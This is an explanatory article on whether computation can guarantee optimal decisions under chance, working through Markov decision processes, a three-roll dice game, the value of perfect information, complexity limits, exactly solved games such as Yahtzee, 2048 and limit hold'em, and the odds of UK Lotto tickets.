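# Whether More Computation Can Guarantee Optimal Decisions When Chance Is Involved

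## What does it mean to decide optimally when chance is involved?

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose when the result of a choice depends partly on chance. It draws on probability theory, economics and computer science, and its problems range from dice and card games to bidding for contracts and steering robots. The usual method is to assign every possible result a probability and a payoff, then search, mostly by computer, for the course of action that does best on a stated measure. Whether enough computing power would always find the best choice is a separate question from what that choice would be worth to the person who makes it, though the two are easily confused.

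A chooser can miss the best result for several reasons. The best course of action may take too long to calculate. The chooser may lack relevant facts, such as the true odds of a game. Or the result may depend on something that the facts available to the chooser don't determine, such as the roll of a die that nobody has thrown yet. Faster computers shorten the calculation, but it is much less clear whether they help with the other two problems.

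When chance is involved, a good decision can turn out badly, or the reverse. For example, betting at even money that a fair die will come up six is a bad decision, even if the bet wins, because it loses five times in six on average. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who coined the phrase "decision analysis" according to the operations research society INFORMS (2026), told Stanford Engineering that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome. The judgment has to rest on what the chooser knew at the time and what anyone could have done with that knowledge.

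### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) illustrates it with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether mail is waiting, and whether someone has asked for coffee. An action is something the decision-maker can do in a state. For each pair of state and action, the model lists the probability of every possible next state, so a robot that tries to move to the next room might get there 90% of the time and stay put the other 10%. States have rewards, and actions may have costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future.

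An MDP assumes that the decision-maker can see the current state, which is often unrealistic. In one version of the example, the robot's mail sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that isn't there 5% of the time. A model in which the decision-maker has to infer the hidden state from noisy signals is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in every situation that can arise. It is more than a plan for the likely course of events, because it also covers the situations that bad luck brings about. Once a policy is in place, chance alone determines the sequence of states and actions that follows. Write $h$ for one such sequence, $V(h)$ for its total payoff and $\Pr(h \mid \pi)$ for its probability under the policy $\pi$. The expected value of the policy is then

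$$EV(\pi) = \sum_h V(h)\,\Pr(h \mid \pi),$$

the average payoff, with each sequence weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is one whose expected value no other policy using the same information can exceed. The phrase about information matters a great deal below.

One more term is the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which the decision-maker plans or collects a score. With a finite horizon there is a systematic way to find an optimal policy, which the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s. It starts at the end. When no steps remain, the value of a state is simply its reward, $V_0(s) = R(s)$. With $t$ steps remaining,

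$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \max_a \Big\{ -C(a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big\}.$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the most that a decision-maker in state $s$ with $t$ steps left can expect to collect, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, and $C(a)$ is the cost of action $a$. $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and the sum runs over all possible next states $s'$. The $\max_a$ means that the decision-maker takes the action that makes the expression in braces largest. Because $V_t$ depends on $V_{t-1}$, the calculation runs from the last step to the first, which is why it is called backward induction. For each state and step, an optimal policy chooses an action that achieves the maximum.

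The horizon can change which action is best. Suppose the robot collects 3 points at each step on which no coffee request is outstanding and 1 point at each step on which no mail is waiting. Delivering mail always works, but delivering coffee works only 30% of the time. If the robot has both in hand and one action left, it should deliver the mail, which earns a certain 1 point, because delivering the coffee earns an average of $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. If it is empty-handed with two actions left, it should also go for the mail. With three actions left, it should fetch coffee instead, because it has time to attempt the delivery twice. Boutilier and colleagues calculate that fetching coffee is then worth 2.43 and fetching mail 2.00.

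Some problems have no fixed last step. A common approach is to discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ somewhat below 1. The total then stays finite, and there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, not on the time step. Charging for each step can have a similar effect. In a course exercise from UT Austin, a player can keep rolling a die, paying 1 per roll, or stop and receive the number showing. The value of rolling is 3 in every state, so the player rolls again on a 1 or 2, stops on a 4 or higher, and may do either on a 3, regardless of how many rolls came before.

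### Three rolls of a die

A game small enough to solve by hand shows what optimal play achieves and what it leaves to luck. A player may roll a fair die up to three times. After the first roll and again after the second, the player can stop and collect the face showing, in dollars, or give it up and roll again. The third roll is final. (*A Collection of Dice Problems* poses the same puzzle for any number of rolls.)

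The state is the face showing together with the number of rolls left, and the only actions are to stop and to roll. Let $v_k$ be the value of the game with $k$ rolls left, just before the next one. Bellman's equation reduces to

$$v_k = \tfrac{1}{6} \sum_{x=1}^{6} \max(x,\, v_{k-1}), \qquad v_0 = 0.$$

With one roll left there is nothing to decide, and the value is the average face, $v_1 = 3.5$. With two rolls left, the player compares the next face with 3.5. A 4, 5 or 6 is worth keeping, and those average 5. On a 1, 2 or 3 the player rolls again for an average of 3.5. Each case has probability one half, so $v_2 = \tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac12 \times 3.5 = 4.25$. With three rolls left the figure to beat is 4.25, which means that the player now throws back a 4 as well. Two faces in six are worth keeping, at an average of 5.5, and the other four lead on to a prospect worth 4.25:

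$$v_3 = \tfrac13 \times 5.5 + \tfrac23 \times 4.25 = \tfrac{14}{3} \approx 4.667.$$

The optimal policy is therefore to stop on 5 or 6 at the first roll and on 4, 5 or 6 at the second. No other policy has a higher average score, but this one still goes wrong fairly often. A player who follows it ends on a 1 whenever the first roll is 4 or lower, the second is 3 or lower and the third is a 1, which has probability $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac16$, or one game in 18. Even a player who rerolls a 4, then a 3, and ends on a 1 has made no mistake. A short program that the GitHub user chris-taylor (2014) wrote for this game gives the full distribution under optimal play: 5.56% each for 1, 2 and 3, 16.67% for 4, and 33.33% each for 5 and 6.

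Now bring in a prophet, an imagined player who sees all three rolls before choosing. The prophet simply takes the highest. The average of the highest of three dice is

$$6 - \frac{1^3 + 2^3 + 3^3 + 4^3 + 5^3}{6^3} = 6 - \frac{225}{216} \approx 4.958.$$

Each term $k^3/6^3$ is the probability that all three dice show $k$ or less. A player who always stops at the first roll averages 3.5, the optimal policy averages 4.667, and the prophet averages 4.958.

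Computation closes the gap between 3.5 and 4.667, and in this game it takes only a few sums. It does nothing about the remaining 0.29. Whatever machine the player brings along, its advice after the first roll can depend only on the face showing, the rules and whatever else is on hand at that moment. The later rolls of a fair die are independent of all of that. Any program that plays the game therefore amounts to some policy, perhaps one with random choices mixed in, and backward induction has already taken the maximum over all such policies. A program that could foresee how the die will land would be working with extra information, and would be partway to being the prophet. (Solved casino games and commercial dice games have the same structure, with many more states.)

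### The price of foresight

Howard put a name and a price on this remaining gap in "Information Value Theory", an article of 1966 that Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprinted. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal the true value of an uncertain quantity, and asked how much a decision-maker should pay. For someone who cares only about the average, the answer is the expected payoff with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected payoff without it. When the clairvoyant reveals everything, the difference is the value of perfect information. In the die game it is

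$$\frac{119}{24} - \frac{112}{24} = \frac{7}{24} \approx 0.29,$$

or 29 cents per game.

The value of a clairvoyant's complete knowledge is a ceiling on what any forecast, survey or expert can be worth, so an investigation that costs more than that is a waste of money. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* likewise describes this value as an upper bound on what is worth spending to find out in advance. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal that nobody can build but that engineers use to judge real engines.

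His own example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96, even though the company will lose the contract in five cases out of eight. Knowing its own cost in advance would add just 1/96 to the expected profit. Knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could then bid just below it or not bid at all. Knowing both would add 29/96, which is more than the sum of the two separate gains.

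The die game behaves the same way. An otherwise optimal player who could see only the second roll in advance would gain about 7 cents per game, one who could see only the third would gain about 20, and one who could see both would gain the full 29. A fourth roll would also raise the ordinary player's average. Backward induction gives a value of 4.944 with four rolls, almost as much as the prophet averages with three. There is a separate body of theorems on how large the gap between the prophet and the ordinary player can become in less favorable games.

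### What a guarantee could promise

The claim that computation "guarantees" an optimal decision could mean at least three things. Boutilier and colleagues ask whether their robot's actions are certain to achieve the goal, whether they maximise an average score, and whether they are likely enough to reach the goal with almost no chance of disaster. They treat choosing between these standards as part of stating the problem. In the die game, each standard leads to different advice.

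If the standard is the best expected value, optimal decisions can be guaranteed, because the policy worth 4.667 has been proved to be at least as good as any other policy using the same information. This guarantee is about the average payoff, so it is much more useful for predicting the results of a long series of games than the result of a single game. The payoff under optimal play has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the average over 10,000 games will be within 3 cents of 4.667 about 95% of the time.

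The standard might instead be a high probability of success, where success means, for example, finishing with at least 4 dollars. The best policy is then to keep the first 4, 5 or 6, which succeeds 87.5% of the time, against 83.3% for the policy with the best average. No policy can reach 95%, and neither can the prophet, because in one game out of eight all three rolls are 3 or lower. If only a 6 counts as success, the best policy is to hold out for a 6, which works in 91 games out of 216, or 42.1%. The prophet succeeds at the same rate, because a player holding out for a 6 recognises it when it comes. Foresight gives no advantage under this standard, so how much a player loses by not seeing the future depends on the player's goal as well as on the dice.

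The strictest standard is success in every case, but in this game no policy can guarantee more than a dollar. On average, one game in 216 produces three 1s in a row, and even a player who knew the rolls in advance could not win more than that.

Expected value is one of several standards for an optimal decision. In "The Foundations of Decision Analysis" (1968), Howard observes that few people would go double or nothing on next year's salary, although the bet is fair. Most people are risk-averse, so they will accept a lower average payoff in exchange for less spread. The usual way to model this is a utility function, which assigns a number to each payoff so that the chooser prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The certain equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the chooser would find exactly as good. In one of Howard's examples, a person prefers a gamble that averages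 $36 and has a certain equivalent of $34 to one that has a higher average but a certain equivalent of $28.

For a die player whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff, a common textbook choice, having one roll left is worth a sure $2.99 instead of $3.50, so a 3 on the second roll is just good enough to keep. Having two rolls left is worth a sure $3.84, so a 4 on the first roll is also good enough to keep. This player averages $4.583, about 8 cents less than the maximum possible average, but ends on a 1 half as often. Backward induction finds this policy as easily as the one that maximizes the average payoff, using utilities in place of dollars.

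| Way of playing | Average payoff | Ends on 1 | Ends on 4 or more | Ends on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first roll | 3.500 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Best average | 4.667 | 5.6% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Keep any 4 or more | 4.625 | 4.2% | 87.5% | 29.2% |
| Hold out for a 6 | 4.264 | 11.6% | 65.3% | 42.1% |
| Cautious (logarithmic) player | 4.583 | 2.8% | 83.3% | 27.8% |
| Prophet taking the highest roll | 4.958 | 0.5% | 87.5% | 42.1% |

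Some policies are better than others whatever the player's attitude to risk. The policy with the best average is more likely than stopping at once to pay more than 1 dollar, more than 2, and so on up to more than 5. Howard calls this stochastic dominance, and it means that anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer that policy to stopping at once. Neither the policy with the best average nor the cautious policy dominates the other in this way, so more computation cannot settle the choice between them until the player supplies a preference.

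### Degrees of difficulty

The die game took only three lines of arithmetic, but larger problems of the same form can be too hard for any computer to solve. Theorists classify these problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the problem's description, which depends on how someone writes the problem down. For example, thirty yes-or-no features (is there mail, is the lab tidy) fit on a page but define about a billion states. A problem given by rules or variables in this way has a compact description, and a method that takes modest time per state may be hopelessly slow relative to the length of that description.

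A complexity class is a group of problems that computers can solve within the same limit on time or memory. Five complexity classes are relevant here.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. This is the usual meaning of "efficient".
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Finding that evidence may take far longer.
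- #P (read "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Probabilities often come down to such counts: if all deals of a card game are equally likely, the chance of winning is the number of winning deals divided by the number of deals.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with a power of the input's length. It is provably larger than P.

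A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. In that sense, complete problems are the hardest in their class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably have none. Every problem in P is tractable, including the P-complete ones. But Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that a fast parallel algorithm for a P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in P, which researchers consider unlikely. Adding more processors therefore probably won't help with a P-complete problem nearly as much as making each processor faster.

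Some problems of planning under chance fall outside all these classes because they are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, even with unlimited time and memory. One example is deciding whether a robot without sensors has a plan, of any length, that reaches a goal with at least a given probability. A search through ever longer plans will eventually find such a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and Boutilier and colleagues report that no general method can tell the two cases apart.

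Classifications like these describe the worst case. They set a limit on how well any algorithm can do on the hardest instances, but the instances that arise in practice may be easier.

When finding the exact optimum is infeasible, an algorithm may still have a guarantee on how close it gets. Its approximation ratio is the fraction of the best achievable value that it is certain to reach on every instance. Even the careless die player's strategy of stopping after the first roll has such a guarantee. With three rolls allowed, it earns 3.5 on average out of a possible 4.667, or three quarters of the optimum. Allowing more rolls lowers this fraction by raising the optimum, but the optimum can never exceed 6. The strategy therefore always earns more than 3.5/6, or about 58%, of the best expected value, no matter how many rolls are allowed.

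## Which games of chance have been solved exactly, and what does perfect play achieve?

Computers have solved several popular games of chance exactly. In *Strongly Solving 2048_{4×3}*, Kaneko and Yamashita (2025) call a game weakly solved when the value of its starting position under best play is known, and strongly solved when the value of every position that can arise is known. A strong solution lets a player look up the best move in any of these positions, even after bad luck or earlier mistakes.

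### Solitaire Yahtzee

In Yahtzee, a player rolls five dice, may reroll any of them up to twice, and then must enter the result in one of 13 boxes on a scorecard, each of which can be used only once. The six upper boxes count the dice that show a particular number, and a total of 63 or more in them earns a 35-point bonus. The lower boxes reward patterns such as straights, with 50 points for five of a kind (a "Yahtzee") and 100 extra for each later one. In the solo game, the player aims for a high total.

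Pape (2026), in *Yahtzee*, gives an upper bound of $7 \times 10^{15}$ on the number of possible states, which is too many to work through one by one. Most of the detail turns out not to matter. If the goal is the highest average, the points already on the card have no effect on which choice is best from now on. A player only needs to know which of the 12 ordinary boxes are full, whether the Yahtzee box is empty, holds a 0 or holds a 50, and how far the upper total has come, counted from 0 to 63. Pawlewicz (2008), in *Techniki algorytmiczne rozwiązywania gier na przykładzie gry w kości Yahtzee*, multiplies these out:

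$$2^{12} \times 3 \times 64 = 786{,}432 \text{ scorecard situations.}$$

Excluding impossible upper totals and merging those that lead to the same future reduces the number of scorecards to 314,880. The order of the dice doesn't matter within a turn, so there are 252 different rolls and 462 ways to set dice aside. A turn has three rolls and two decisions about what to keep, which makes $3 \times 252 + 2 \times 462 = 1{,}680$ positions per scorecard. This gives about 529 million positions in total, which backward induction can work through from the full scorecard to the empty one.

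Tom Verhoeff, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, solved solitaire Yahtzee in the 1990s. *Optimal Solitaire Yahtzee Player* (Verhoeff, 1999) describes the program, which ran on a workstation with two 200 MHz processors and 512 MB of memory. Others solved the game independently, including Phil Woodward of the drug company Pfizer, as Science News reported. Massey (2001) needed nine minutes of computing, and Pawlewicz cut the time to about 30 seconds on a desktop PC. Optimal play averages 254.59 points. TUE, Verhoeff's university, also publishes the exact value, a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have more than a hundred digits.

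Slides from UC Davis (2014) reproduce a table by James Glenn, who published his own solution in 2006. In the table, a greedy player averages 218.05 points, and the better of two rule-of-thumb strategies averages 244.87. Perfect play therefore averages about 10 points more than a good rule of thumb. But the standard deviation of a single optimally played game is 59.61 points, about six times that gap. A perfect player and a rule-of-thumb player would each have to play about 280 games before the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages shrank to the size of the gap.

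Verhoeff (1999) warns that the program does not guarantee a score near the expected one in any particular game. In a million simulated games, the optimal player's totals ranged from 73 to 845, but the averages of two such runs were 254.51 and 254.65. The Yahtzee box and the bonus for extra Yahtzees together account for about 68% of the variance between games, calculated from the covariances that TUE lists. The optimal player enters a zero in the Yahtzee box in two games out of three.

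Perfect play can score lower in the worst case than a more cautious strategy. TUE gives a sequence of rolls on which the optimal player finishes with 12 points, whereas a player who cared only about the worst case could guarantee 18. That cautious player would do badly on average.

Pape tested how close a program could come to perfect play by learning from its own games, without being given the solution. After a million training games, the best agent averaged 241.78 points, about 5% below the optimum. It made Yahtzees as often as the perfect player but earned the upper bonus in only 25% of games, compared with 68% for perfect play. At 35 points each, the missed bonuses lowered its average by about 15 points. That is more than the total gap of 12.8 points, so it must have gained a little elsewhere. The bonus is hard to learn because it rewards choices made many turns earlier. An exact table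 takes half a minute to compute, so the experiment is more a test of these learning methods with modest computation than a way to get better at Yahtzee.

| Final score of at least | Perfect play | Pape's best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| 250 | 48.4% | 36.9% |
| 300 | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| 400 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A perfect Yahtzee player scores below 250 in more than half of all games, although the average score is above 254. A few very high scores, mostly from repeated Yahtzees, pull the average up.

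### 2048 on a smaller board

The video game 2048 has a much larger state space. Numbered tiles lie on a grid, and the player slides them all in one of four directions. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile with double the value, and the player scores that value. After each move, a new tile appears in a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 90% and a 4 otherwise. The game ends when no move is possible.

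2048 is usually played on a 4 by 4 board. Kaneko and Yamashita strongly solved the 4 by 3 version, which has 1,152,817,492,752 reachable states. The optimal policy scores 50,724.26 on average from the most common start, two tiles of 2.

A trillion states would not fit in an ordinary computer's memory, so Kaneko and Yamashita divide them up by the sum of all the tiles, which they call the age. Sliding and merging leave the sum unchanged, because two 8s become one 16, and the new tile raises it by 2 or 4. A move from a position of age 100 therefore leads to a position of age 102 or 104, and the game never returns to an earlier age.

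The program uses this order twice. It first works upward from the opening positions and lists every position of each age, which took about 25 hours. It then works back down to calculate values, which took about 40 hours. It needs only a few neighboring ages in memory at a time, and no age contains more than 298 million states. The program ran on one computer with a 16-core processor and used about 32 GiB of memory. The finished table of best moves takes up less than 300 GiB.

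Chance also makes such games harder to solve than chess-like games of similar size. A chess program can skip a line of play as soon as it finds one refutation, a standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. This doesn't work in 2048, because the value of a position is an average over every tile that might appear.

Kaneko and Yamashita also calculated the expected score if each new tile, a 2 or a 4 at the usual odds, always landed in the most helpful empty cell. It rises to 82,705.6, more than 60% above what perfect play earns under the real rules. The opening tiles matter far less, since starting with two 4s instead of two 2s lowers the expected score by about 7 points.

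The full 4 by 4 game is still unsolved because it has many more states than the smaller boards. The 3 by 3 game has 48,713,519 states, and the 4 by 3 game has about 24,000 times as many, which is a factor of nearly 29 for each added cell. At the same rate, the 4 by 4 game would have almost 700,000 times as many states as the 4 by 3 game. Solving it by the same method would take roughly 5,000 years on the same computer and about a million terabytes of storage. These rough estimates are probably too low, since a bigger board also allows bigger tiles. A large enough computer would still solve the game, because it is finite and its odds are known.

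### Playing to win a match

In a two-player game, the goal is to outscore the opponent, so the policy with the highest average score is not always the best one. Pawlewicz gives an example from the end of a two-player Yahtzee game. One player has 198 points, with the three of a kind and Yahtzee boxes still open. The opponent has 205 points and also has two boxes left. The first player has just finished rolling and can either score the roll as three of a kind or enter a zero in the Yahtzee box.

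| Choice | Average final score | Expected match points (a win counts 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter three of a kind | 214.3 | 0.130 |
| Sacrifice the Yahtzee box | 213.2 | 0.540 |

The higher-scoring choice adds 14 points and brings the player to 212, a total that only an unlikely Yahtzee could raise and that is usually too low to win. Entering a zero in the Yahtzee box instead leaves open the three-of-a-kind box, which can be worth up to 30 points.

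*Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo*, by Hemmer and Ong (2026), analyzes a game in which players fill a 3 by 3 board with sums of two dice, mark a matching square after each roll, and try to complete a line. Hemmer and Ong computed the exact expected number of rolls for all 2.36 billion boards, and the best one needs 6.31 on average. But when both players use the same rolls, a board that averages 12.77 rolls wins 53% of the time against one that averages 11.37. A roll that both boards can use helps both players, so the winner depends on how each board does on the remaining rolls.

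Accounting for the opponent also makes the calculation much larger, because each player's score becomes part of the state. Pawlewicz concluded that computers of 2008 could compute an optimal table for two-player Yahtzee but not for the three-player game. For larger games, he built an approximate strategy that he reports is indistinguishable from the optimal one in practice (Pawlewicz, 2011).

He analysed 24 million two-player games from a Polish website to find out how much perfect play would gain against people. Optimal play would win about 4 more games in 100 than the best human players did, and about 9 more than typical regulars. If evenly matched players each win half their games, a perfect player would win roughly 54 games in 100 against the best players and 59 against typical regulars, so it would still lose about two games in five to the regulars.

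### Backgammon

Positions in Yahtzee and 2048 never repeat, because Yahtzee's boxes fill up and the sum of the tiles in 2048 rises. Other games can return to an earlier position, so backward induction has no last step to start from. *Optimal strategy in the game Risk or Safety* (Jehn, 2026) shows how to solve one such game, in which players take turns tossing a coin. Each head earns a point, and the player may either bank the points and pass the turn or toss again and risk losing all unbanked points on a tail.

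If both players need only one more point, let $x$ be the chance that the player about to toss will win. Heads wins at once. Tails puts the opponent in exactly the same position, so

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1 - x), \qquad x = \tfrac23.$$

In longer races, every position where a player has a choice adds another equation of this kind, which takes the maximum over the player's options. Jehn solved these equations for races of up to 20 points. With perfect play on both sides, the player who starts a race to three wins 6 times in 11, or 54.5%.

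Nobody has solved the full game of backgammon. It has the same kind of loop, because a player can hit an opposing piece and send it back to the start. It also has about $10^{20}$ positions, according to Gerald Tesauro of IBM, so a table with one byte for each would fill 100 million terabytes.

Strong programs estimate the value of a position instead of looking it up. Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, started with an untrained neural network for scoring positions and learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted the network to reduce the difference between its latest estimate and its earlier ones. According to Portland State University's *Machine Learning* (2002), it later gained hand-written features and a shallow search, and came to play about as well as the best humans. For hard decisions, a program can also play out the rest of the game thousands of times with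 random dice and compare the average results.

Being much better than the opponent is still no guarantee of winning a short match. The First Internet Backgammon Server, which has rated players since the 1990s, uses a formula for the chance that the weaker player wins:

$$P(\text{upset}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,D\sqrt{N}/2000}},$$

where $D$ is the difference in rating and $N$ is the number of points needed to win the match.

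| Rating difference | 1-point match | 5-point match | 25-point match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44% | 37% | 24% |
| 400 | 39% | 26% | 9% |
| 600 | 33% | 18% | 3% |

The percentages are predictions from the formula the server uses to adjust ratings, not counts of real results. They do show how slowly skill overcomes luck. An opponent rated 600 points lower, a very large gap, would still win one 1-point match in three.

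### An opponent who cannot be outthought

In backgammon, both players see the whole board. When players move at the same time or hide their cards, a good policy may have to be random, which limits what any opponent can achieve.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose a player chooses each of the three moves with probability one third, and the opponent cannot predict the choice. Whatever the opponent plays, it wins a third of the time, draws a third and loses a third. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the average is

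$$\tfrac13(1) + \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac13(-1) = 0.$$

The same is true of any mixture of moves, including one chosen by a very powerful computer that has studied every earlier round. A child with a fair die can therefore hold any rival to an even result on average. The die matters because people who try to pick at random tend to fall into patterns. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, always playing paper gains an average of 0.1 per round. More computation can help find such a pattern, but the even mixture has none.

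If both players choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, neither can gain by switching policies. Game theorists call such a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. It does not necessarily win as much as possible from a weak opponent, and in this game it wins nothing on average from a player who overuses rock.

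### Poker

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two hidden cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt between rounds of betting. Bowling, Burch, Johanson and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015) that they had "essentially weakly solved" the game. It has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ states, but many look the same to a player who cannot see the other's cards. Grouping those states together, and treating equivalent suits as the same, leaves about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ distinct situations in which a player has to decide.

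Their program started with only the rules. It played against itself repeatedly, and after each round it shifted its play in each situation towards the actions that would have done better than its current mix of actions. This method, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, brings the policy ever closer to an equilibrium but never quite reaches it. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days, or about 900 years of work for a single core.

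"Essentially" has a precise meaning here. The team calculated how much a perfect opponent, who knew the program's entire policy, could win from it. The answer was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. They then imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so even after a lifetime of about 61 million hands, the margin of error would be

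$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per hand. That is slightly more than the most the perfect opponent could win. A lifetime of play would not be enough to tell this policy from an exact solution with 95% confidence.

If both players play perfectly, the dealer wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the other player, so the two have to swap seats to make the game fair. Over both seats, the near-equilibrium policy loses at most about one big blind per thousand hands on average, whoever the opponent is. Unlike the even randomiser in rock-paper-scissors, it also gains from some of an opponent's mistakes, such as folding very strong hands. But a player who studied a particular opponent's habits could often win more. The protection also applies only to two-player games, since with three or more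 players, two of them can hurt the third even if the third follows an equilibrium policy.

Perfect play does not guarantee a winning poker session. Over 1,000 hands, the total result has a standard deviation of about 158 big blinds. A player with an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand will be 50 big blinds ahead on average, but will be behind in about 38% of such sessions.

Chance can decide a poker hand after the players have made all their decisions. In an example from *Variance reduction* (2024), all the money is in the pot and one card is still to come. One player has three kings, and the other needs a card that completes a straight or a flush. Of the 44 cards that could come last, 15 win for the player who is behind, or about one in three. Players sometimes agree to deal the last card twice and let each deal decide half the pot. Each player's average share stays the same, but the standard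 deviation falls from 0.47 of the pot to 0.33.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges an army and has to identify the opponent's pieces from how they move. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of $10^{535}$ game states, far too many for the methods that solved limit hold'em. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on the Gravon online platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

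A newer system went further in September 2026. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that researchers from MIT, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Stanford built a program that beat top-ranked human players by a large margin, which no earlier system had done. It also outplayed the next best programs and cost far less to train. These gains came more from better algorithms than from a larger computing budget, as the researchers combined more efficient training with new methods for calculating during play when information is hidden.

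Beating every human is a weaker result than solving the game. For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues could calculate the most a perfect opponent would win against their program. Nobody can do that calculation for full Stratego, so nobody knows how far the new champion is from perfect play.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to explain a strong program's defeats. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a week on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month run on the public ladder. It also beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, losing 26% and 36% of the games. In Yahtzee, players can use an exact table to tell bad luck from bad decisions at each move. Generals.io has no such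 table, so it is unclear how many of those defeats a better player would have avoided.

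## Can any amount of computation beat a fair lottery?

A lottery player only has to decide what to buy, so there is far less to compute than in Yahtzee or poker. Suppose the draw is fair in a strong sense, meaning that every combination is equally likely, each draw is independent of earlier ones, and nothing that exists beforehand gives any information about the result. (Some real draws have been secretly predictable, which is a separate problem.) Every ticket then has the same chance of winning, so using a computer to analyze all past results doesn't improve a player's chance of picking the winning numbers.

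### What a ticket is worth

In UK Lotto, a machine draws 6 balls from 59. Chalkdust's *How much will I win on the new National Lottery?* works out the chance of matching all six one ball at a time. The first ball is one of the player's numbers with probability 6/59. If it is, the second matches one of the remaining five with probability 5/58, and so on:

$$\frac{6}{59}\times\frac{5}{58}\times\frac{4}{57}\times\frac{3}{56}\times\frac{2}{55}\times\frac{1}{54} = \frac{1}{45{,}057{,}474}.$$

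The calculation is the same for any six numbers, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is as likely as any other choice. The only way to raise the chance of a jackpot is to buy more combinations. *Tackling the 6/49 Lottery and Debunking Common Myths* (2026) notes that the chance grows in proportion to the number of different tickets.

Since June 2026, each £2 line has counted in two rounds with separate sets of balls. The table combines the odds with the new prizes listed in *Lotto in huge revamp from tomorrow with two chances to win*.

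| Numbers matched | Chance per round | Prize | Average value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10.3 | £1 | 9.7p |
| 3 | 1 in 96 | £10 | 10.4p |
| 4 | 1 in 2,180 | £50 | 2.3p |
| 5 | 1 in 144,415 | £1,000 | 0.7p |
| 5 and the bonus ball | 1 in 7,509,579 | £1 million | 13.3p |

These prizes are worth 36.4p per round, or 72.9p per line. The jackpot starts at £2 million, shared across both rounds according to Asian Trader's *Two huge new National Lottery games launching this summer* (2026). Even if a winner in either round could take all of it, it would add only 8.9p, so a £2 line returns at most about 82p on average. The jackpot would have to pass £28 million before a line was worth its price, and even more in practice because winners may have to share it.

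The old rules were worse for players. The same calculation for a £2 million jackpot gives about 63p per line, valuing a free Lucky Dip the same as a paid line.

### Why betting systems fail

A player might hope to do better over a long series of bets by varying the stakes and choosing when to stop. Let $M_n$ be the player's fortune after $n$ bets. The fortune is a martingale if

$$E[M_{n+1} \mid \text{everything known after bet } n] = M_n,$$

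which means that the next bet neither gains nor loses on average, whatever has happened so far.

Fair bets gain zero on average no matter how the player sets the stakes. Suppose a program calculates the next stake, $s$, from the entire history of the game. If each pound staked gains zero on average given that history, the stake gains $s \times 0 = 0$ on average. After any fixed number of bets, the player's average fortune is therefore what it was at the start, no matter how long the program runs or how sophisticated it is. With Lotto tickets it is lower, because each ticket returns less than its price on average.

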